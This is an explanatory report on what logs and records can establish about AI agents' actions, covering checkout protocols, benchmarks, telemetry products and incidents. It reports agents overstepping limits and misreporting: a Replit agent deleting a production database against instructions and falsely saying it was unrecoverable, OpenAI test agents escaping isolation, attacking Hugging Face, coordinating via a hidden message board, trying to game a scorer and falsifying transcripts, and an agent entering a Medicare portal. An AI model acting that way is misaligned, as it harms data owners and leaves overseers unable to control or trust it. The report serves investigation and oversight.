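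In the version of OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* for purchases inside ChatGPT, OpenAI signs the body of each request to the merchant. For the merchant's reply, the spec lists an idempotency key and a request identifier as headers, but no signature. The merchant can therefore check that a request came from OpenAI unaltered, but if the merchant later disputes what cart it returned, OpenAI has only its own copy. The content of a reply also needs checking. In one of the spec's sample replies, an item with a base price of 300 cents has a subtotal of 0 and a total of 330. This is presumably an error in the documentation, but a harness that checked the sums would catch the same error in a real reply.

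The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) separates the cart from the checkout. Shopify's *Cart MCP*, which implements UCP's cart, treats its totals as estimates. Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents* recommends a checkout session when the buyer needs final values. The $52 in the cart would be an estimate, so the developer should also keep the checkout's figures.

The cart is also unreliable evidence of whether the user went on to buy anything. UCP's *Cart Capability* (2026) lets the merchant clear a cart after checkout but does not require it. An investigator who looks up the cart the next day may find ink and paper still in it, even if the purchase was completed, or may get "not_found", which could mean only that the cart expired. The investigator therefore needs the order record to establish whether the user bought anything.

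### What a signed checkout proves

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds signatures to the record. In April, Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reported that Google had contributed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that version 0.2, which still has a pre-release number, adds support for purchases made while the user is away.

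When the user is present, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out roughly these steps:

1. The merchant signs a checkout, which lists what the user would be buying.
2. The agent prepares a checkout mandate, an authorization that contains a hash of the signed checkout, and a linked mandate for the payment.
3. The user sees the checkout and signs on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model involved.
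4. The merchant verifies that the hash matches its checkout and returns a signed receipt.

If the price of ink rose after the user approved the cart at $52, a checkout for $55 would have a different hash, so the approval would not cover it. The merchant could honour the old price, or refuse and sign a new checkout for the user to approve. The user would also have seen the paper on the screen before paying.

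If the user will be away at checkout, they approve a set of constraints in advance, and the agent later signs the final checkout with its own key. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines a constraint on the items as a list of entries, each with a quantity and a set of acceptable products. The merchant checks that the cart fills every entry and contains nothing else. In the ink example, the user's list calls for one item, so a cart with only the ink would pass. The agent's cart contains two items, so at least one would be left unmatched, and the merchant would have to reject the purchase and return a receipt with the error.

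The $40 limit is harder to express. AP2 defines two checkout constraints, which cover merchants and items. Its limits on amounts are in the *Payment Mandate* and apply to the payment. A $40 cap there would rightly stop the $55 purchase, but it would also stop a $37 cartridge with $5 delivery, which meets the user's request. Developers can define further constraints, and a per-item price limit seems an obvious one to add.

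AP2 treats verified mandates and receipts as evidence of what the user and each company saw. This evidence needs careful interpretation if the user was away during the purchase, because they saw the constraints but never the final cart. The mandate also covers only the moment of approval. It would prove that the paper was in the checkout, but not who had added it to the cart or that it had been there since the day before.

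Different parties may hold different amounts of this evidence. AP2 lets the holder of a mandate leave out the text of the checkout and show only its hash. For privacy, the agent must show a merchant only the constraints that the merchant needs to check. If the user approved four brands of ink, the merchant's copy might list only one. The shopping agent's operator is therefore most likely to have all the evidence, and should store the signed checkout, the user's constraints and both receipts together. AP2 does not cover how the evidence is retained or retrieved.

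The signatures also depend on exact text. If two programs write the same cart with its fields in a different order, the hashes will differ, so UCP requires the data to be written in a standard form before signing. It also requires the mandate to include the merchant's full reply and signature, so that the mandate's signature covers the merchant's. A developer who stores only a tidied-up version of the cart may be unable to verify the signature later.

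### Tests that judge agents by the final state

Several tests of agents check the database rather than the agent's account of what it did. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer-service conversations and compares the database at the end of each one with a correct version prepared in advance. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the database must be identical to the single correct outcome, and the agent's messages must contain any required information, which a program checks by searching for particular strings. *τ-bench* has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

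*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends this method because it removes subjective judgement. The method works well in a test because the designers control most of the formula. They choose S0 and write f, and nobody else changes the data during a run. They also write each task to have one correct result. For the ink purchase, they would have had to decide beforehand whether the paper belonged in the order, though a real user might accept either answer.

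The check can pass an agent that did nothing. In one airline task, a customer wants to cancel a ticket and get a refund. The agent is supposed to look up the booking, find that the ticket is non-refundable, and decline. The database should therefore stay unchanged, and no particular text is required. An agent that left the booking alone but falsely promised the customer a refund would also pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that quits at once scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. An agent can also pass the string search by returning all the data it has when the required text is short, such as "4".

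The final state also doesn't show what an agent read but didn't change. An agent that looked through other customers' orders before handling the right one would leave the same database as an agent that did not. An agent that cancelled a flight by mistake and then restored every field would also pass, though with a real airline somebody else could have taken the seat before it was restored. These failures appear only in the calls and the event history.

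The successor, τ²-bench, makes it harder to tell who produced the result. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that in the benchmark's 114 telecom tasks, both the agent and the simulated user can operate tools, as in a technical support call where the customer changes a setting on their phone. A correct final state could result from good instructions by the agent or a lucky guess by the user, so the record needs to show who made each change.

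Knowing the starting state does not make a run repeatable. *Divergent Paths* (2026) ran several models 50 times each on the same 200 tasks from τ²-bench. GPT-5-mini succeeded in some runs and failed in others on 123 of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so on 94. The 200 tasks had passed a screening with another model, so the proportions may not hold for the whole benchmark. An investigator who restores the old database and reruns the agent may get a different result, so a rerun cannot replace a snapshot from the day of the incident.

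*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a newer test in the same family, gives a coding agent a client's requirements, business records and an existing codebase, and asks it to build a customer-service agent. The test then scores that agent on how well it serves simulated users, rather than comparing the code with a stored answer. The best configuration, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, passed 23.9% of the simulations, compared with 82.2% for a version written by experts. Scoring behaviour makes sense here because many different programs could do the job. It also means that an investigator with a copy of the finished code may not find a fault until somebody runs it.

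### Replit: an agent's account of what could be recovered

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business-software community SaaStr. Lemkin had told it not to make changes without permission. He wrote on X that the agent told him a rollback could not restore the data because it had destroyed all versions of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and said that the company had backups and was starting to separate development and production databases automatically.

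Whether data is recoverable depends on state outside the database. A copy must exist, it must be recent enough, and somebody must be able to restore it. A statement by the agent is evidence about these things only if the agent checked them, and the log should show whether it did. In an invented case of the same kind, the useful entries would be:

```
11:58  before   rows=4,812  latest_backup=08:00
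12:00  call_R   delete_all_rows  completed
12:01  after    rows=0      latest_backup=08:00
12:02  message  "The data cannot be recovered."
12:30  restore  from=08:00  rows=4,790
```

The log contains no call that checks for a backup between 12:00 and 12:02, so it gives no basis for the message at 12:02. The line above that message shows that a backup still existed. The restore succeeded, but the backup dated from 08:00 and returned 22 fewer rows than the agent had deleted. Without the count from 11:58, the owner would see a working database and might not notice the missing rows. Even an equal count would not prove that the rows were the same, which would require comparing their contents or hashes.

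An agent can also make the opposite mistake and describe a permanent deletion as reversible. A harness can guard against this by looking up the latest backup before it allows a destructive call, and holding the call if there is none. In Lemkin's case, someone who believed the false alarm might have started to rebuild the database by hand, or deleted the project along with the backups that could have restored it.

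## Where records are made and what each one misses

A log can contain only what the component that writes it can observe. In the refund for order 48213, one company might run the model, the shop the harness, and another company the payment service. An investigator may need records from up to six places: the model provider, the harness, a gateway between agents and tools, the operating system and network, the tool provider, and the user's own device.

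### What each recording point can capture

The model provider, the company that runs the model, receives the model's whole input and generates the output, so it can record the instructions, the tool definitions, the proposed refund and any reasoning. It can't see whether the harness sent the refund, and can only infer this from a reply in the next input. It also can't see anything the harness removed from a reply, or a key the harness attached outside the input. *Visibility into AI Agents* points out that a user may be able to build one agent from several companies' systems, so a provider's record may cover only part of a run.

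The harness can record the most because it handles the customer's message, the proposed call, any approval, the outgoing request, the raw reply and the delivered text. Whether the payment service acted still has to be inferred from the reply, and the harness has no record of what employees or other programs do to the same order. It can also miss what programs started by the agent do. Anthropic says that its coding agent, Claude Code, does not pass its logging settings on to such programs, so an application that produces its own logs needs separate settings.

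Some companies route tool calls through a gateway, a program that forwards each call or refuses it. A gateway can record arguments, credentials and raw replies in one format for every agent in the company. Anyone reading its records has to infer a call's purpose, and also which run the call belongs to unless the harness sends an identifier. A gateway does not record calls that the harness blocked or that reached the service by another route. In the PocketOS case, the agent sent its deletion command with a token it had found on the user's machine. A gateway that handled only the agent's assigned tools would probably have missed that command.

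The operating system can record which programs started, which files they opened and which addresses they contacted, whatever route the agent took. Most network traffic is encrypted, though, so a network log of the refund might show that the harness sent two kilobytes to the payment service at 14:02:07, but not the order number or amount. A reader would have to work out from the time which tool call caused the connection.

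The payment service can record each request it receives, the credential used, what the request changed and what the service sent back. It also has the history of everyone else's changes to the order. Unless the credential or the request identifies the caller as an agent, this can only be guessed from the pattern of requests. The service never receives the customer's complaint about the broken lamp, and its log has no entry for a request that fails to arrive.

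The user's device matters little as a source of records when a customer chats with the shop from a phone. When an agent works on the user's own computer, that computer may hold the only copy of the cookies, the browser history and the file where the agent found a key. A reader can infer from these what the agent did locally, but not how a remote harness shortened a reply.

### The seven items at each point

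The table shows the most that each of the six recording points could record of Ezell and colleagues' seven items. In practice, each point usually records less.

| Item | Model provider | Harness | Gateway | Operating system and network | Tool provider | User's device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Proposed calls | Proposed, blocked and sent calls | Calls routed through it | Programs, files, connections | Requests that arrived | Local clicks and commands |
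| Returned data | Delivered text | Raw reply and delivered text | Raw reply | Size and time | What it sent | Pages shown locally |
| Usage instructions | Prompt, and training if it trained the model | Prompt | Tool descriptions that pass through | None | Descriptions it published | What the user typed |
| Access | Secrets in the input | Credentials it attached | Credential presented | Files the agent read | Credential presented and its permissions | Where the user kept the credential |
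| Personalization | What the input mentions | Login it used | Login it forwarded | None | Profile and history it holds | Cookies and settings |
| Tool state | What replies mention | What replies mention, plus its own snapshots | What replies mention | Local files | Full state and history | Local browser and files |
| Errors | Errors in the delivered text | Messages and timeouts | Messages and refusals | Crashes, failed connections | Its own errors, with causes | Errors on the screen |

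Ezell and colleagues claim that much of this information "would be evident within activity logs", which correspond to the columns for the model provider and the harness. The claim holds up well for actions, returned data and instructions, apart from the agent's purpose and whatever the model learned in training. It holds partly for access and errors. The harness can log the key it attached, but not always what that key permitted at the time, and it can log an error code whose cause lies inside the service. Personalization and tool state are mostly missing from the activity log unless the tool includes them in its replies, as the shopping protocols do with a cart.

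So a complete activity log covers about half of what they ask for, and much less if it leaves out content. No single column covers access, as the PocketOS case showed.

### Why deployers and tool providers both need logs

The tool provider could supply most of what the activity log lacks. As *Visibility into AI Agents* notes, a deployer can generally see everything its agent produces, while a provider sees only the requests made to its own service. The deployer's log is therefore better for studying how a tool affects the agent. The shop, for example, can see that a timeout led the agent to request the same refund again.

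The provider is better placed to study what the tool does. Suppose agents from forty shops each repeat a refund when the payment service takes longer than ten seconds. Each shop sees one odd retry in its log, but the payment company sees all forty and can tell that its slow replies are producing duplicate requests. Some problems arise only when many agents act together. The paper gives the example of many agents overloading a system by moving data or money at once, which would be harmless if only one agent did it.

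According to the paper, tool providers will probably have strong reasons of their own to keep logs, since they can use them to change an interface or prevent abuse. This is convincing for refunds, which a payment company has to account for anyway, but less so for a public product manual. The manufacturer gains little from recording which agent read which version of the page, even though someone investigating the bathroom lamp case would want that record.

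Deployers' logs are easier to avoid than logs kept by the services an agent contacts. If a user downloads a model and runs the agent on their own hardware, there is no deployer to keep a log, but those services can still record the agent's requests. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that cloud companies could also notice large deployments by their heavy use of computing resources. That usage alone would show that someone was running a lot of software, but almost nothing about any one tool call.

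### A tool-side log without the content

A service may log a request and still leave out what the request contained. Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster, makes this an explicit setting. An agent that maintains the shop's systems might operate the cluster through the Kubernetes API server, which can write an audit event for each request. Kubernetes' *Auditing*, the project's own documentation, defines four levels:

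- None: no entry.
- Metadata: the requesting user, the time, the resource and the type of operation, without the content of the request or response.
- Request: the metadata and the content of the request.
- RequestResponse: the metadata and the content of both.

Suppose the agent raises the shop's maximum refund from $200 to $2,000 by changing a stored setting. In simplified and invented form, the entries would be:

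```
METADATA         14:10:03  user=ops-agent  patch  configmap/refund-limits

REQUEST          14:10:03  user=ops-agent  patch  configmap/refund-limits
                 request:  replace /data/max_refund with "2000"

REQUESTRESPONSE  14:10:03  user=ops-agent  patch  configmap/refund-limits
                 request:  replace /data/max_refund with "2000"
                 response: max_refund="2000"  currency="USD"
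```

The Metadata-level entry shows that the agent changed the refund limits, but not what it changed them to. The Request-level entry includes the new value. None of the three entries includes the old value, because a request of this kind contains only the change, so an investigator also needs a snapshot from before 14:10.

An administrator can set different levels for different resources, and the first rule that matches a request applies. Kubernetes's sample policy records most changes to stored settings and to secrets, such as passwords, only at the Metadata level. This makes sense for secrets, because a fuller entry would copy the password into the log. The shop's refund limit would probably fall under the same rule, even though it is not confidential and an investigator would need its value.

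The Kubernetes API server logs nothing if an administrator starts it without a policy file. With a policy file, it still doesn't log requests that match no rule, because the default level is None, according to Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)*.

Even with good rules, a missing entry is weak evidence that nothing happened. When the API server sends audit events to another system, by default it buffers up to 10,000 of them and drops events if the buffer overflows. The server counts the events it loses through export errors, and an investigator should ask for that count along with the log. An administrator can instead choose a strict mode, in which a request fails if the server cannot log its arrival. This makes the log more dependable, but a logging fault could then stop the cluster from accepting requests.

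### The developer's browser and the user's browser

Either the developer or the user can control the browser an agent uses. OpenAI's Operator used its own browser, so OpenAI could in principle record a run's cookies, pages, clicks and network connections together. A developer who controls the browser also knows that no other tab interfered. The website's log may help too, because the requests come from the developer's network rather than the user's home.

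An agent working in the user's browser may share the user's profile, login and network address. In the example of the ink cartridge and the $18 pack of paper, suppose the user added the paper in another tab at 09:03, while the agent was working. A harness that logs only the agent's actions would have no entry for the paper. The shop's log would list both items under the same session, so an investigator could easily conclude that the agent had bought something nobody wanted. To distinguish the user's actions from the agent's, the developer would need a recorder inside the browser that marks which clicks came from the agent, and the user would have to agree to it.

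A recorder in the user's own browser also poses more of a privacy risk to the user. A screenshot might include a private email in the next window, and the list of cookies reveals which sites they visit. A developer that relies on users to volunteer such details might receive them only after an incident, and by then the user may have cleared the history or updated the browser.

A browser run by the developer creates its own privacy risk, because the user has to sign in to shops and email inside it, and passwords and private pages then pass through the developer's systems. It can also change what gets recorded, since a site may show a fresh browser different prices or a bot check that the user would not have seen on their own computer.

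### What four products record

Current products differ in how much content they record and in who has to turn the recording on.

| Product | When it records | Details of the call | Returned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Once someone turns telemetry on | Tool arguments optional, shortened if long | Size; text optional, for some successful calls |
| Cowork | Once an administrator sets a destination | Tool arguments always, shortened if long | Size only |
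| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Automatically, where the organisation uses auditing | Resources, type of access, plugins | References to files and messages |
| Copilot Studio agents, in Agent 365 | Automatically, with exceptions | Inputs, shortened if large | Outputs, shortened if large |

Claude Code can send events in OpenTelemetry's format to a log system the customer runs. By default, the event for a completed tool call includes the tool's name, whether the call succeeded, how long it took and how many bytes went in and came out. Recording the arguments requires an additional setting. Even with that setting on, according to Anthropic, Claude Code cuts off individual values after 512 characters and the whole set after roughly 4,000.

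A call that a rule or a person rejects produces no result event, only a separate decision event. If the shop had connected its own refund tool through the Model Context Protocol, the decision event would by default name the tool only as "mcp_tool", so a reader could tell that a call was rejected but not that it was for a refund. The event shows whether a person or a rule rejected the call, but not which of several possible rules it was.

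Recording the text that a tool returned requires a further setting and a tracing feature that is still in beta. This covers files, shell commands, web pages and Model Context Protocol tools, but only when the call succeeds, and it leaves out images and PDFs that the agent reads. A customer who needs more can record Claude Code's complete requests to the model, which include the system prompt, the messages and the tool definitions. These requests would show the text the model received from earlier tool calls, but not the tools' raw replies.

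By contrast, Anthropic states that events from Cowork, which runs in its desktop app, always include the user's prompts and the tool arguments, and it advises customers to filter these if they are sensitive. For returned data, the documentation lists only a size. If Cowork had fetched the lamp's manual, the log would show that the reply was about 50,000 bytes, but not what the manual said about damp rooms. If the company restricts network access and the log's destination is not on its list of permitted addresses, the system discards the events without a warning, so an administrator can believe that logging works when it does not.

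The Microsoft 365 Copilot audit record is organized by resource. For each file or email, Microsoft lists fields for what Copilot did (read, create or modify), whether it succeeded, and any policy that blocked it. Other fields identify the agent, its version and the plugins in use. A web search appears as the plugin "BingWebSearch", and that entry alone doesn't show the query or the pages. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* says that Microsoft deliberately limited this log to metadata. Splunk sells log-analysis software and is not the best authority on Microsoft's intentions, but its account fits the fields Microsoft lists.

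The text of prompts and answers is stored outside the audit log. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), a post on an independent site for administrators, describes compliance records in the user's mailbox that contain the encoded conversation and the files Copilot consulted. An investigator who searched only the audit log would miss these records.

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's platform for building agents, and Agent 365 is its service for overseeing them. Microsoft says that Agent 365 automatically captures each use of an agent or tool, but it lists exceptions. Agent 365 does not capture sessions in which the user has not signed in, agents that serve several organisations, or agents whose names are longer than 42 characters. The name "Customer Support Agent for Lighting Returns" has 43 characters, so Agent 365 would not log an agent with that name.

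### Faults in the logs and whether anyone fixed them

Some logs omit events that their documentation says they record. In August 2025, *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, published by the security-training company Pistachio, disclosed that Microsoft 365 Copilot had sometimes used a file in an answer without listing it in the audit log. Pistachio noticed the fault on 4 July while testing one of its products. Microsoft rated the fault "important", scheduled a full fix for 17 August, and told Pistachio that it did not plan to inform customers.

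The fault appears to be fixed. In one independent test on 22 August, Office 365 for IT Pros found the files in the audit record. The fix could not add entries that Copilot had already failed to write. Pistachio warns that any organisation that used Copilot before 18 August may have an incomplete log. It does not estimate how many entries are missing, and probably only Microsoft could. According to an update to the post, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had reported the problem a year earlier.

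When a person opens a file in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, the audit log receives a file-access entry. According to Pistachio, when Copilot opens the file for that person, the log receives a Copilot entry instead. Pistachio considers this correct because the person did not open the file directly, but it means there was no separate file-access entry that might have exposed the omission in Copilot's.

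Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that Copilot Studio was not logging four kinds of administrative change that Microsoft's documentation said it logged: changes to an agent's sign-in requirements, conversation logging, sharing and publication. These changes matter to an investigator because they determine who could use an agent and what record of that use would exist. Datadog reported the gaps in September 2025, and Microsoft fixed all four by early October.

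In November, Datadog Security Labs found that changes to sign-in requirements and to conversation logging were again missing from the log or appeared only occasionally. Microsoft's engineers said in March 2026 that they could not reproduce the problem. Datadog sells monitoring products, so it benefits from such findings, but its post gives dates and describes repeated tests, and it had confirmed the earlier fix. Datadog had also reported a fifth event, which Microsoft said was logging as intended. Microsoft updated the documentation to match and left the logging unchanged.

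Other faults give an entry the wrong meaning. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code logged some technical failures of a permission request as refusals by the user, so a "user_reject" entry in an older log may describe a broken connection rather than a decision. An investigator needs to know the software's version to interpret the entry.

### Joining the logs, and how the join fails

To combine records from different points, an investigator needs an identifier that appears in all of them. For the refund, a complete set might be:

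```
HARNESS          14:02:07  trace=7f3a  call_A  issue_refund  sent
GATEWAY          14:02:07  trace=7f3a  call_A  forwarded
PAYMENT SERVICE  14:02:08  trace=7f3a  req_71  received
PAYMENT SERVICE  14:02:09  trace=7f3a  req_71  completed  refund=R-310
```

The trace identifier links the four lines even though the payment service uses its own request number. When tracing is on, Claude Code can pass such an identifier in a standard header named traceparent, which it adds to its requests to Anthropic's model service and to Model Context Protocol tools that it reaches over the web. Shell programs receive the same information as an environment variable, a setting that a program inherits when it starts. Within Claude Code's own events, one identifier links everything that followed from a prompt, and another links a tool call to the decision that allowed it.

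The join can fail if the harness never sends the identifier. Anthropic says that Claude Code does not send the header to third-party model providers. By default, it also omits the header when customers route model requests through their own proxy, because some proxies reject unfamiliar headers. The setting that changes this default also controls the identifiers for tools and shell programs. A company that puts a proxy in front of the model to get better records may therefore lose the link to its tools unless it changes that setting.

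The service also has to store the header once it arrives. A payment service that ignores traceparent will log only req_71, so the investigator will again have to match records by order, amount and time.

Identifiers within one product can also be unreliable. Claude Code numbers its events, but the count restarts with each new process, so a session resumed the next day may contain two events numbered 12. Anthropic advises customers to sort events by time and use the number only to order those with the same timestamp. The saved transcript contains matching identifiers, but its format is internal and changes between versions, so a program that joins the transcript to the events may stop working after an update. Cowork's documented fields include an identifier for the prompt but none for the individual tool call. If a prompt leads to two calls to the same tool, a reader has to match each decision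 to its result by order.

Microsoft lists a thread identifier and message identifiers among the fields for Microsoft 365 Copilot. An investigator can use these to look up the text in another store, as long as that store still has it.

Identifiers could also link an agent's actions across companies. *Visibility into AI Agents* proposes that agents attach one to significant outputs, for example as a header on a request to a bank. If the identifier is unique to an agent, a regulator that receives a complaint about a scam could trace the payment to the deployer and ask it to investigate or shut the agent down. An identifier that shows only that an agent was involved would let the bank distinguish agents from people but would not lead to any particular log. Either kind is useful only if nobody has falsified it.

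The chain of identifiers may also not lead back to a person. Anthropic warns that when people tag Claude in a shared Slack channel, it works under the organisation's shared identity, so the user fields in its telemetry do not reliably show who tagged it. If an employee asked for a refund this way, the shop would have to search the Slack channel for the message that started the task, even though every identifier from the harness to the payment service could match.

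## What logs established in real incidents, and how far they could be trusted

In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered from their separate records that they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI had been testing its models' cybersecurity skills on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. Some escaped this isolation, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. In its technical report, OpenAI describes this as an unintended result of the agents' attempts to solve the test tasks.

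Both companies studied the attack, as did two outside organisations. Each had different records, and they reached somewhat different conclusions.

### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI. Hugging Face had used AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which let it draw up a timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. It could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used.

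Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. Many of these records came from outside Hugging Face, because the agents had used a code sandbox run by another company's customer as their base. While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face retrieved some of the logs they had left there and matched them with its own platform's logs.

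According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the attack entered Hugging Face's production systems only on 11 July. The production logs could have shown little of the previous two days, so the account of those days depends heavily on evidence from the sandbox.

The agents had administrator control of that sandbox and could in principle have changed its logs. Hugging Face's own log provides an independent check only for actions that reached its platform. Hugging Face retrieved only some of the logs, so the agents probably took more than 17,600 actions.

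Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions Hugging Face recovered had failed, so a log of only successful actions would have omitted most of them. Fortune also quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's analysis, as saying that every destructive command the agents sent to the cloud service included a setting that asked for a simulation instead of the real action. That setting is an argument, and OpenTelemetry leaves out arguments by default, so its log of the same commands would look like a series of attempts to destroy data.

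### One credential for many agents

The agents installed software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted for its research. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for this service, so the credential could show that a request came from one of them, but not which one.

Agents used the shared credential to leave messages for one another in the package service. OpenAI says they did not need to exploit a vulnerability to do this, so a check for invalid credentials would not have caught it. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads. Separate credentials would have made it easier to tell which agent wrote each message, but they might not have stopped the messages, because an agent could leave one using only the permissions for installing packages.

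OpenAI also had earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the package service. The responders took the service offline and preserved its storage.

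OpenAI says one of its teams had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Better logs would not have solved that problem, because OpenAI's staff had found the evidence twice before the attack but had not passed it on to the people who needed it.

### How the two investigations met

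On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own package service, but at first nothing connected that alert with Hugging Face.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders searched files they had preserved from an account at a third company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Agents had used the account to store material for their attacks. The responders found Hugging Face credentials in the files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of them during its own incident response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this reply as the moment when OpenAI realised that both companies were dealing with the same incident.

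OpenAI is slightly more cautious and says that the matching credentials made this possible. Somebody else could have stolen the same credentials. But Hugging Face had also found the hostname (the network name) of OpenAI's package service and the same account at Organization 1. Either the hostname or the account alone could have an innocent explanation, but two unrelated attacks would be very unlikely to share the credentials, the hostname and the account.

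Nobody had designed any of these as a shared identifier, and the match depended on what the agents happened to leave behind. Both companies also had to have kept details they could compare. Keyed fingerprints of the stolen credentials would have been enough, without the secrets themselves.

### What the outside investigators received

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' reasoning, and a copy of the main message board.

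The copy contained about 20 million entries, of which roughly 1.2 million began with the two letters that agents used to mark a message. Most of these were fragments of files, because an agent had to split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries. The marked entries formed over 70,000 messages and files when reassembled, so counting each entry as a message would have given a total about 17 times too high.

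Wijk and colleagues estimated how much was missing by picking 100 messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. But most of the transcripts had gaps, partly because the agents' environments had restarted, so the investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the activity. A log alone doesn't show what it omits, but any developer can estimate roughly how many entries are missing by looking in it for a sample of entries from a second log.

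The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the action times in the time available, so the investigators had to estimate them. The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

OpenAI assembled the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. These transcripts are useful for learning how the attack worked, but they provide little evidence of how common the behaviour was, because runs without those signs were unlikely to be included. The later set of 1,196 covered agents that had used the message board, whether or not they attacked anyone.

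About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the analysis leaves out those that never used the board, so it does not show that more than half of all the agents would have joined.

### Two explanations of the same attack

Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Hugging Face had the agents' commands but not their reasoning or most of their messages. Its explanation was reasonable given that evidence, and Hugging Face presented it as an inference.

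The second explanation is probably better. Stated reasons can be misleading, but here they matched messages the agents had sent one another for days. Many agents had also concluded that their tasks were impossible, in which case a stolen solution would have been of little use.

An investigator who had only the transcripts might also have accepted the agents' description of the scorer. The agents believed that it would read their transcripts to check how they had found each answer, but Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such check. The investigators found the error because they could also learn how OpenAI had set up the test. This is one reason why Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep system documentation along with activity logs.

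### How independent was the investigation?

The investigators had far less access than METR had recommended. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* includes METR's list of what outsiders would need for a thorough investigation.

| Access that METR recommended | Access in this investigation |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol was available, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
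| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI selected, and no direct access to its infrastructure |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

The most serious limitation is that the main model was unavailable, so nobody outside OpenAI could rerun a situation with one detail changed to see whether the agents still attacked. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not use the model either. According to its technical report, OpenAI had stopped all use of the model on 25 July, four days before the investigators arrived. Stopping its use was a sensible precaution, but it removed a way to test explanations for the attack.

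The agreed scope also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response, so the only public account of the decision on 27 June to let the run continue comes from OpenAI.

Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice and gave them more data. They revised their report considerably each time. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited the published excerpts of raw reasoning to thirty. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

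In a footnote to the same report, Wijk and colleagues say METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and consider the investigation a good precedent. Readers cannot check what the report left out, but they can take this pressure into account.

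### The Medicare portal: found in August, reported in September

The case of the Australian government portal depends even more on the developer's records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that an internal OpenAI agent was assigned to research medical spending. It tried unsuccessfully to get non-public data from one health agency, then got into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, another government agency, and retrieved public and non-public data.

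An OpenAI agent got into a Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI found this out in August, during a review it had started after the Hugging Face attack. Australia learned of it from an email that reached a public inbox on 10 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI has said it wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

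The government counts 84 days between the access and the email, apparently because it took the two dates from different time zones. By Information Age's times, the access took place between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was still 18 June in UTC. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September in eastern Australia, which was 9 September in UTC. The gap is 83 days in either time zone. The extra day doesn't affect the criticism of OpenAI. But an agency whose logs used local time could have missed the access by searching only 18 June, so every timestamp should include its time zone.

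The email contained several statements that OpenAI could not fully confirm from its own side:

| OpenAI's statement | Record that could confirm it | Who would have it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read parts of program files and settings | The full text that the portal returned | OpenAI, if it kept returned data |
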